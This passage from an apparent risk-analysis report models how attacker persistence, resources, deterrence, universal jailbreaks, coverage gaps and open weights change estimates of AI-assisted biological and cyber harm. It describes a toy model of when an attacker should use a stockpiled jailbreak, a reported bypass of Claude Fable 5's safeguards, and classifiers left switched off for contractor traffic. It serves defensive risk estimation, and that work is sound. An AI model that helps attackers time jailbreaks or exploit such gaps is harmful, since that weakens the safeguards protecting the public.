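Persistence matters so much because the chance of success rises steeply with time. The survey's median respondent thought someone with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering would have a 0.8% chance of making influenza virus after three months, 3.5% after six and 7% after twelve. Combining those answers with Righetti's persistence estimates gives the following:

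| Time invested | Share of people | Chance of making the virus | Successes per 10,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 6 months | 16% | 0.8% | 13 |
| 6 to 12 months | 8% | 3.5% | 28 |
| A year or more | 8% | 7% | 56 |

The 8% of people who spend a year or more trying produce 58% of the successes. In Righetti's own calculation from the survey data, they produce 63%, and everyone who spends at least six months produces 85%. Respondents' individual answers spanned several orders of magnitude, so these shares are much less certain than they look.

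Righetti concludes that AI would raise the risk a great deal only if it helped the people who now stop after three to six months. The table supports this. It also shows that speed alone would not produce the scenario in which AI raises the success rate of people with a bachelor's degree by ten percentage points, from 1% to 11%. Halving the time needed would roughly double their success rate, to 2%. Even if everyone who tried for a month had the odds of someone who now invests a year, the rate would be 7%. AI would also have to make people better at the work to reach 11%.

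### Who reaches the later barriers

The persistent few produce most of the successes in the laboratory, so they also make up most of the people who face the remaining barriers. Suppose those barriers let through 20% of people who would give up within a year and 60% of people who would carry on for longer. The barriers would then let through 23% of everyone who tries for a month, but 43% of those who have already made the virus. An analyst who accurately measured the barriers on typical beginners would therefore underestimate the chance of getting through by almost a factor of two.

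The same selection happens between the steps of a single task. Righetti applies a 3% error rate from surgery to 14 laboratory steps, which gives a 65% chance of getting through all of them. Righetti points out that this is too low, because a surgeon who has done ten operations without a mistake is probably better than average.

Repeated failure at one barrier selects in the opposite direction, leaving mostly attackers who can't get past it. In the earlier case, a tenth of attackers succeed on 10% of tries and the others never do. After 20 tries, most of the able attackers have succeeded, and the rest make up only about 1% of the people still trying. The chance that the next try works has fallen from 1% to roughly 0.1%. A provider therefore shouldn't judge its safeguards by users who fail week after week, because they are an unusually harmless group.

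### What resources change

Persistence depends partly on money, since someone has to pay for the time. The research organisation RAND designed a scale for the theft of AI models that sorts attackers by what they can put into one operation. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the scale's five levels, which it calls operational capacities.

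| Level | People | Time | Budget | Other advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Amateur | One, with limited expertise | Several days | $1,000 | None |
| 2. Professional opportunist | One capable professional | Several weeks | $10,000 | Own hacking infrastructure |
| 3. Crime syndicate or insider | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | Major infrastructure, or an insider's access |
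| 4. Leading cyber-capable institution | 100, from several professions | A year | $10 million | State resources, such as legal cover |
| 5. Top-priority state operation | 1,000, some years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | State infrastructure built up over decades |

Resources can change every term in the formula for repeated tries. Money pays for more tries and for starting again after a setback, and a larger staff can make several tries at once. Specialists raise the chance that a try succeeds and can lower the chance that anyone notices it. These advantages multiply. The attacker with s at 1%, d at 4% and patience for 20 tries had a 13% chance of success. If a well-funded group doubles s to 2%, halves d to 2% and never gives up, its chance is 50% per run, and with five runs it is 97%. (The five runs are unlikely to be fully independent, so the true figure would be somewhat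 lower.)

Money alone is not enough for an attacker to succeed. Righetti cites an estimate that the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo spent about $60 million on weapons of mass destruction, twice the estimated cost of South Africa's biological weapons programme. The cult failed repeatedly with biological agents and turned to the nerve gas sarin. A common explanation is that its members lacked hands-on laboratory skill, which is difficult to buy quickly. An attacker's budget should therefore raise the estimated chance of success only at the barriers that money helps overcome.

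Resources hardly matter at some barriers because the defender has left a gap. The experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues judged it feasible even for amateurs to steal secrets from AI companies in several ways, including by using exposed passwords and exploiting badly configured systems.

An attacker's chance of success changes most when they can run a model without a provider. Some companies publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and an organisation with enough computers can run such a model itself. It can then train away the model's refusals, and there is no account to ban, so the provider's safeguards have a pass-through probability close to one. However, the model may be less capable than the best ones behind a provider's safeguards. A state might also steal the weights of a better model. RAND lists 38 ways to steal weights, of which eight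 are probably out of reach for the three lowest of its five attacker levels but feasible for at least one of the top two.

### Why evidence about novices says little about states

Those eight methods show why nobody can extrapolate from weak attackers to strong ones. A test with amateurs would find a success rate of zero for each method, however many amateurs took part, so it would not help estimate a foreign intelligence agency's chance of success.

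A novice may fail because the model refuses to help, a DNA supplier rejects the order or a neighbour calls the police. A state can avoid these barriers by employing virologists, making its own DNA and giving its staff legal cover. Even excellent evidence that the barriers stop novices therefore doesn't show that they would stop a state.

RAND warns that analysts will overestimate the obstacle for a state if they price an attack at the cost of developing it from nothing, because the state has often paid for the tools already and can reuse them. The most capable states can also run level-four operations more than 100 times a year. If each operation had only a 2% chance of success, 100 of them would give an 87% chance of at least one success.

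There is less evidence about well-resourced attackers than about novices. Experts agreed much more closely about what attackers at the three lower levels of capability could do than about the top two. Many national security specialists told RAND that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public, so a count of detected operations would be too low.

AI does not necessarily add more risk from states than from novices. States already have experts, so the same model might give them less uplift, and fear of retaliation may keep them from using what they build. The cyber models of Murray and colleagues cover attackers from several of RAND's levels, and in these models AI does not consistently help either weaker or stronger attackers more. An estimate for states therefore needs its own number of attempts, baseline and pass-through probabilities. Righetti's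 model leaves states out, and Righetti suggests reading its results as a lower bound on the total biological risk.

### Saving a jailbreak for a better model

Well-resourced attackers can also wait. *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* (2026) presents a toy model of an attacker who has found a strong jailbreak and can use it now or save it for a more capable AI model.

Waiting is risky because the jailbreak may stop working, for instance if the provider improves its classifiers or another person finds the same weakness and reports it. The toy model gives the jailbreak a half-life of h months, so the chance that it still works after Δ months is 2^(−Δ/h). Waiting is also rewarding, because AI capabilities double every τ months and each doubling adds one unit of value to the attacker. A jailbreak worth $100 today would be worth $200 after one doubling and $300 after two. The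 expected value of waiting is the product:

2^(−Δ/h) × (1 + Δ/τ)

Each further month of waiting adds 1/τ units of value and loses a share (ln 2)/h of the value built up so far. The attacker should stop waiting when the gain and the loss are equal, which happens at

best delay = max(0, h/ln 2 − τ)

The essay takes τ to be 4.3 months, based on the evaluator METR's estimate of how quickly the length of task that AI can complete is doubling. METR's estimate in November 2026 was about 3.6 months. With that figure, an attacker should use a jailbreak at once if its half-life is less than about two and a half months, and wait if it is longer. For a half-life of six months, the best wait is about five months.

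The incentive to wait is weaker than these delays suggest. In the six-month case, waiting raises the expected value by only about a third, and the attacker accepts a 44% chance of ending up with nothing. The attacker may also be arrested or lose interest. If there is an even chance of that every six months, the effective half-life drops from six months to three, and the best delay drops to about three weeks. Most of Righetti's lone actors give up sooner than a six-month half-life implies, so the toy model fits patient organisations much better than lone actors.

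The results also depend on how value grows. The essay assumes a fixed gain per doubling and acknowledges that this could be wrong in either direction. If the value itself doubled every 3.6 months, an attacker with a six-month half-life would gain by waiting forever. If value had already levelled off, for example because today's models can do everything a fraudster needs, the attacker would have no reason to wait.

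Two more assumptions are that attackers plan ahead and that providers repair the weaknesses they discover. According to the essay, it is reasonably likely that some very well-funded groups are stockpiling jailbreaks, as groups already do with software flaws, but the essay includes no direct evidence of this. It also reports that some new models are vulnerable to very common jailbreaks. If a provider never repaired anything, an attacker could use the same jailbreak today and again next year, and would gain nothing by holding it back.

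If the model is even roughly right for some attackers, the attacks that providers observe are a biased sample, because they come from people who are impatient or whose jailbreaks would soon stop working. A year with few observed serious jailbreaks could mean that few exist, or that their owners are waiting. The essay adds that some capable people may not have started looking, because current AI models are too weak to be useful to them. A pass-through probability estimated for one AI model therefore cannot safely be applied to a much stronger successor, even if the safeguards are the same.

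Providers have another reason to pay for reports of jailbreaks. In this model, if rewards and regular testing bring a jailbreak's half-life below about two and a half months, attackers no longer gain by saving it for later. If they use it right away instead, the provider has a chance to see it.

### Barriers that deter

The number of attempts, held fixed so far, also depends partly on the chance of success, because people consider their odds when deciding whether to try. *How to Quantify Deterrence and Reduce Critical Infrastructure Risk* describes deterrence as a change in the benefit an attacker expects from a course of action, compared with the alternatives. Righetti gives the example of two would-be attackers, one who expects to need a year for a 1% chance of success and one who expects to need three months for a 20% chance. The second seems more likely to begin.

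*A Framework for Estimating the Value of Deterrence* (John, Dillon and colleagues, 2022) gives an invented example in which an airport considers using sniffer dogs. Without dogs, there is a 5% yearly chance of an attack with explosives and a 5% yearly chance of one with firearms, and security staff stop 70% of either kind. With dogs, the chance of an explosives attack falls to 1% and staff stop 90% of them, while the chance of a firearms attack falls to 4% and staff stop 80%.

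| What changes | Expected loss per year | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $44.3 million | |
| Fewer attacks only | $16.1 million | $28.2 million |
| Better interdiction only | $18.8 million | $25.5 million |
| Both | $8.6 million | $35.7 million |

The two separate savings add up to $53.7 million, which is more than the airport stood to lose. They overlap because staff can't stop an attack that the dogs have already deterred. The mix of attacks also changes, with firearms rising from half to four fifths, so an average interdiction rate calculated for the old mix would be wrong for the new one.

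When a safeguard deters weaker attackers, those who still try are more capable on average, so the number of attempts and the average chance of success can't be estimated separately. Suppose there are 100 potential attackers, half with a 4% chance of success and half with 16%, which gives ten expected successes. A new safeguard halves everyone's chance, and the weaker half then decide not to try. That leaves 50 attempts with an 8% chance each, or four expected successes. Someone comparing the records before and after would see the average chance fall only from 10% to 8%, and might conclude that the safeguard is a poor barrier, even though it halved every attacker's chance. Another analyst might halve the number of attempts for deterrence, halve the average chance from 10% to 5%, and wrongly predict 2.5 successes.

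Red teams can't measure deterrence, because companies pay them to try to get past safeguards. Deterrence depends on what attackers believe, and John and colleagues point out that estimating it requires some understanding of how attackers perceive risk and what they want. An effective safeguard may deter no one if nobody has heard of it, and a widely advertised one may deter people it would not have stopped.

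*Understanding the Role of Deterrence in Counterterrorism Security* (Morral and Jackson, 2009) discusses the possibility that deterred attackers will switch to another target, which the defender may value just as highly. An earlier working paper, *Assessing the Benefits of Homeland Security Efforts* (Jackson, 2007), warns that violent groups change their behaviour to recover the effectiveness they lose to a new defence. The benefit of a barrier is therefore likely to shrink over time unless the defender keeps adjusting too.

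The link between odds and attempts also increases AI uplift. If AI doubles the chance of success and the number of attempts rises in proportion, successes quadruple instead of doubling. Righetti uses judgement to set the increase in attempts in the scenario with AI help, and suggests that future work could link the two factors in a formal model.

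## What happens to the estimate when a safeguard fails for everyone at once?

An AI provider's safeguards can become much weaker overnight. Someone who discovers a universal jailbreak can post it online, and everyone who reads the post can get past the safeguards almost as easily as the discoverer did. The provider can restore the safeguards just as suddenly by fixing the weakness. Material controls and policing seldom fail in this way, since a supplier that wrongly fills one order doesn't weaken the checks at other suppliers. A single pass-through probability for AI safeguards is therefore an average over time, and the right average depends on how long attempts last.

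### Good days and bad days

Suppose a provider's safeguards normally let through 5% of attempts, but for 18 days a year a public jailbreak defeats them completely. If attempts are brief and spread evenly over the year, the average pass-through probability is

(347 × 5% + 18 × 100%) / 365 = 9.7%

The 18 days are a twentieth of the year but account for half of the attempts that get through. Faster repairs that cut them to nine would lower the average to 7.3%, and so would halving the normal pass-through probability to 2.5%.

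The 18 days begin when attackers can first use the jailbreak, which may be well before the provider learns of it. If a jailbreak circulates unnoticed for two weeks and then takes four days to repair, training classifiers faster can shorten only the last four days. Anthropic pays outside firms to watch public forums and black markets for signs of jailbreaks, which could shorten the time a jailbreak goes unnoticed.

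The 9.7% also holds only if attackers don't respond to news of the jailbreak. Suppose there is normally one attempt a day, but three a day while the jailbreak is public. Over the year, 71 attempts would get through instead of 35, and the average pass-through probability would be 18%.

Rare, long failures are harder to estimate than frequent, short ones. A safeguard that fails for 180 days once a decade lets through the same average of 9.7% of attempts over ten years, but the rate is 5% in nine of those years and 52% in the other. A provider with only three or four years of records would probably have seen only the 5% rate.

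### Why long projects gain less from a short gap

In an earlier example, an attacker needed 90 answers, could use two a day, and spent half a day on evasion for each one, so the project took 90 days. If a public jailbreak removes the need for evasion for 18 of those days, the attacker gets 36 answers in that time and needs another 54 days for the rest, so the project takes 72 days instead of 90. An attacker who needs only four answers could get them all in the first two days of the jailbreak.

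Longer projects are more likely to overlap with a gap. A 90-day project overlaps with an 18-day gap if it starts within a window of about 108 days, so its chance of overlap is 30%, compared with 5% for an attempt that takes an afternoon. But in this example the long project can save at most 18 days, so an analyst who treated every overlap as a complete failure of the safeguards would greatly overestimate the risk from long projects.

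This reasoning fails if attackers can collect answers in advance. Someone who knew all 90 questions at the start could ask them in one day and save the replies, so an 18-day gap would be as useful to them as a permanent one. This is less plausible for laboratory work, where many questions arise only after something has gone wrong.

### A simulated jailbreak

Clymer and colleagues use their uplift model to simulate the sudden loss of all safeguards. Novices begin attempts at random times, and at a chosen moment a universal jailbreak appears. They run the simulation many times to estimate how often attempts succeed before and after that moment. The risk rises quickly, then levels off at a higher rate. With the example's inputs, the risk takes three months to cross the developer's threshold, so a developer who can respond within one month has enough time. If no repair works, the developer can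 restrict access to the model.

The three months start when the jailbreak appears and the one month starts when the developer identifies the problem, so the developer has about two months to notice it. This is one reason Clymer and colleagues want red-teaming to continue throughout deployment, with testers who search the internet for jailbreaks and have money to buy them on the dark web.

The margin also depends on how close the risk was to the threshold before the safeguard failed. In the worked example for the uplift model, the protected assistant added $77 million of expected harm a year and the unprotected one added $162 million. If the figure rose steadily from the first amount to the second over the year after a jailbreak, it would pass a threshold of $100 million after about three months, but a threshold of $80 million in less than two weeks.

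Clymer and colleagues assume in the simulation that a jailbroken assistant is as helpful as one without safeguards. This is probably pessimistic, given the poor results of the jailbreak group in Anthropic's small planning trial. They also assume that an attacker's rate of progress depends only on their current chance of success and the assistant they are using. For example, an attacker might take three months to reach a 1% chance of success with the protected assistant, but only six weeks with the unprotected one. If a jailbreak appears at the end of those three months, the attacker continues as if they had spent six weeks with the unprotected assistant. Similarly, a repair slows attackers down but doesn't set them back, because they keep the answers they already have.

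The remaining assumption, that the jailbreak doesn't change the number or timing of attempts, is the most doubtful. A publicized jailbreak could attract people who would not otherwise have tried. They would still need time to finish their attempts, but the risk would rise further and might cross the threshold sooner.

The three-month delay exists mainly because the simulated attackers have months of work to do. Clymer and colleagues say that a month would be too slow if a jailbreak let someone cause large-scale harm within a few days.

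### Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

*Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) is Anthropic's account of a real bypass that tested how quickly the company and a government could react. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 to a small number of trusted organisations doing defensive cybersecurity work. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards.

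Researchers at Amazon then reported a way past those safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. After learning of the report, the US government imposed export controls on both models on 12 June. The order barred foreign nationals from using them, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

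Anthropic spent the next two weeks reviewing the evidence with the government and Amazon. It found that weaker models, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested (at least eight) could also write the exploit demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had exposed only routine defensive work and none of the abilities that set Mythos 5 apart.

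The company nevertheless trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding. The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again from 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day. Paubox's *Commerce Department lifts export controls on two Anthropic AI models* describes this outcome as an agreement between the company and the department.

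The government seems to have wanted Anthropic to do much more than fix one weakness. Myle's *The White House Wants Anthropic to Block All Jailbreaks* reports that the Commerce Department had never before used export rules to force a commercial AI model offline, and that the White House demanded that Anthropic eliminate jailbreaks altogether. Experts told the outlet that this was impossible and that the standard would stop every company from releasing leading models.

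Some critics denied that there had been a jailbreak. Techzine's *Fix this code* cites one of them, Katie Moussouris, the chief executive of Luta Security, who says no other outside expert has read the report behind the ban. More than a hundred security experts called on the government to withdraw the controls.

In a risk model, much of this dispute is about uplift. If an attack has a 3% chance of success with the weaker models that anyone can use, and the same 3% with the help that the bypass obtained from Fable 5, then the bypass provides zero uplift, even if it works every time. Anthropic's comparison is fairly strong evidence of zero uplift, because anyone with the Amazon report and access to the other models could check it. But the comparison covers only the vulnerabilities in the report. On 12 June, officials could not have known whether the same technique would also obtain more dangerous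 help, and the company's tests took two more weeks.

A demand for zero jailbreaks is harder to justify from a risk estimate. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model completely robust. A limit on expected harm doesn't require complete robustness, only that the remaining jailbreaks allow little enough harm. As a safety margin, Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless. A jailbreak that only gets these requests answered counts as a failure in a test of block rates but adds almost nothing to the risk.

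In this episode, suspending the models was immediate, but training a classifier, testing it and satisfying the government took about two and a half weeks. The simulation's one-month response looks realistic by comparison, although a company might move more slowly without a government order.

### Scoring how bad a jailbreak is

The two sides had no agreed way to describe how serious the Amazon finding was. After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Assessors score a jailbreak on four axes and add the scores to get a provisional level.

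| Axis | What a high score means | Nearest term in a risk model |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Help far beyond existing tools, even for experts | Increase in the chance of success if nobody intervenes |
| Breadth of capability gain | The same technique works for many tasks and targets | Share of the needed requests that one discovery unlocks |
| Ease of weaponization | Little effort or skill with AI needed to turn the technique into an attack | Evasion cost |
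| Discoverability | The technique is public or easy to find | Share of attackers who have the technique |

Capability gain and ease of weaponization correspond most closely to terms in the uplift model. Discoverability affects the pass-through probability for attackers as a group. That probability is low while only one researcher knows the technique and rises once it is public. Breadth has no exact counterpart in the model, because a technique that works on many targets can also increase the number of attempts.

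The scale has no axis for how many people want to attack or whether the provider or the police would notice them. It accounts for damage mainly through the top score for capability gain, which requires severe consequences. It also has no axis for how long the jailbreak will keep working, although this accounted for half of the successful evasion in the 18-day example. Assessors may raise the final level if no repair is likely soon, but they cannot lower it below the provisional level.

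Adding scores is a reasonable way to combine factors that multiply, as long as a point represents the same multiple on every axis. If each point meant three times the risk, a jailbreak with two extra points would be nine times as serious. Adding works less well when one factor is near zero. A technique that only a trusted researcher knows scores zero for discoverability but keeps its points on the other three axes, even though it would add almost nothing to an estimate of current harm until somebody else found it. Keeping those points may be right when deciding what to repair first, since somebody else might find the technique tomorrow.

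A zero for capability gain ends the scoring, and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw before then, when no other tool could, would have been serious. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects Log4Shell. If Anthropic's account of the Amazon bypass is right, that bypass would presumably also score zero or close to it.

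The rating therefore measures what one jailbreak adds to existing tools. As weaker models improve, a jailbreak's rating can fall from CJS-3 to CJS-0 while the total risk from AI-assisted hacking rises. A government that cares about total risk would need to track it as well as the rating.

### Eleven months without classifiers

Jailbreak scores cannot reveal a safeguard left switched off. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* disclosed such a gap, which led the company to revise its February risk rating. According to The Next Web, the biological classifiers did not run on any traffic through the platforms where contractors rate and test the company's models from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access to the platforms, and they generated around 133 million exchanges.

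The safeguard failed because a setting meant for internal use turned off both blocking and logging. Outside firms had vetted the contractors, but many of those firms lacked screening that could stop even the weaker attackers in Anthropic's threat models. Anthropic thinks an attacker could probably have been hired, for example as a red-teamer.

The company later used one of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, to review every message people sent during those months. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read the other 62, along with 30 of the red-teaming transcripts chosen at random. They found a handful of conversations that might have had both harmless and harmful uses, but no clear misuse. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most conversations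 were short.

The absence of misuse is reassuring about what happened, but it is weak evidence about how dangerous another such gap would be. Righetti's central estimate is that 0.3 in a million people with a doctorate in laboratory biology would try to start an epidemic each year. Even if all 50,000 contractors had such doctorates, the expected number of attackers among them over eleven months would be about 0.014, so finding no misuse was very likely however weak the safeguards were. The main danger is that an attacker might learn of the gap and take the job because of it.

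An analyst can account for gaps in coverage in the same way as for gaps in time. If safeguards let through 5% of attackers where they run, and 5% of attackers use a route where they don't, the overall pass-through probability is

0.95 × 5% + 0.05 × 100% = 9.75%

This case is almost the same as the case of the safeguard that failed for 18 days a year. The estimate depends on the share of attackers who use the unprotected route, which could be much higher or lower than that route's share of traffic.

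The same setting turned off logging, so the barriers failed together. Suppose classifiers let through 5% of attackers and monitoring independently misses half of those, so 2.5% get past both. If 1% of attackers use a route with neither barrier, the total rises to about 3.5%. Adding another safeguard that depends on the same setting would not stop the attackers who use that route.

The contractor gap also bears on an assumption in the safety case by Clymer and colleagues. Their hypothetical developer argues that the safeguards will stay in place because company procedures require it and no outsider seems both able and motivated to remove them. The gap at Anthropic arose without an outsider removing anything. A regular count of exchanges that no classifier had checked would have tested coverage more directly than any amount of red-teaming, provided the count included traffic marked as internal.

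Anthropic found another failure at its contractors in April 2026, after an outside tip. A few contractors had exploited a flaw to get a key that let them use models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, they could use Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, with no classifiers to block biological content. Anthropic contained the access within 90 minutes of learning about it. Mowshowitz argues that someone who claims to have got around the classifiers may well have had access to a model without them, rather than found a jailbreak.

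Some gaps are deliberate. Anthropic exempts certain users from the classifiers after checking their organisation's legitimacy, policy compliance and information security. The estimate should include these users too, with a pass-through probability based on how well the checks work. Anthropic says that discovering the contractor gap made it think other, similar problems were more likely, so the estimate should also allow for unprotected routes that nobody has found yet.

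### When the weights are public

Publishing a model's weights makes the loss of provider safeguards permanent, because the developer can't withdraw copies that other people already run without refusals or accounts. No repair can bring the pass-through probability back down. In the uplift model, the attacker's chance of success becomes roughly that of someone using the assistant without safeguards, apart from the money and effort needed to set the model up.

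Once a model's weights are public, the provider's refusals and bans drop out of the estimate, leaving material controls and policing as the outside barriers. In the earlier example, an attempt had a 1% chance of success without AI and a 5% chance with a model's full help. Safeguards that let through a quarter of attackers brought the average down to 2%. If material controls then stop half of the attempts that would have succeeded, and the police stop a fifth of the rest, the final chance is 0.8%. With public weights, every attacker can get the model's full help, so the same controls and policing reduce the chance from 5% to 2%.

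The remaining barriers become more valuable. If better screening halved the share that gets past material controls, it would reduce risk by 0.4 percentage points while the provider's safeguards were working and by 1 point once the weights were public. The police might also be less effective, because no provider could see the conversations and report them.

Public weights also reduce the value of safeguards on other models. Suppose an open model raises the chance of success to 3%, while a better, closed model would raise it to 5%. If the closed model's safeguards let through a quarter of attackers, the average chance of success would be 3.5%, because the rest could use the open model. The safeguards would prevent 1.5 percentage points of risk, down from 3 when the alternative was no AI. Once an open model reached 5%, they would prevent none, even if no red team could break them.

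Material controls and the police seldom stop cyberattacks, so when a safeguard fails for everyone, much depends on the victims' own defences. Clymer and colleagues explain that these defences reduce the damage from a successful attack, or the chance that an attack succeeds with or without AI, but don't increase the evasion cost. Defenders can also use AI, for example to find and repair flaws in critical infrastructure.

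Some people argue that open models could be safe on balance for this reason, but Clymer and colleagues do not analyze that argument. Under the basic equation, if an open model doubled the chance that an attack succeeds, defenders would have to use it to halve the damage to keep the expected harm the same, and more than halve it if the model also attracted new attackers.
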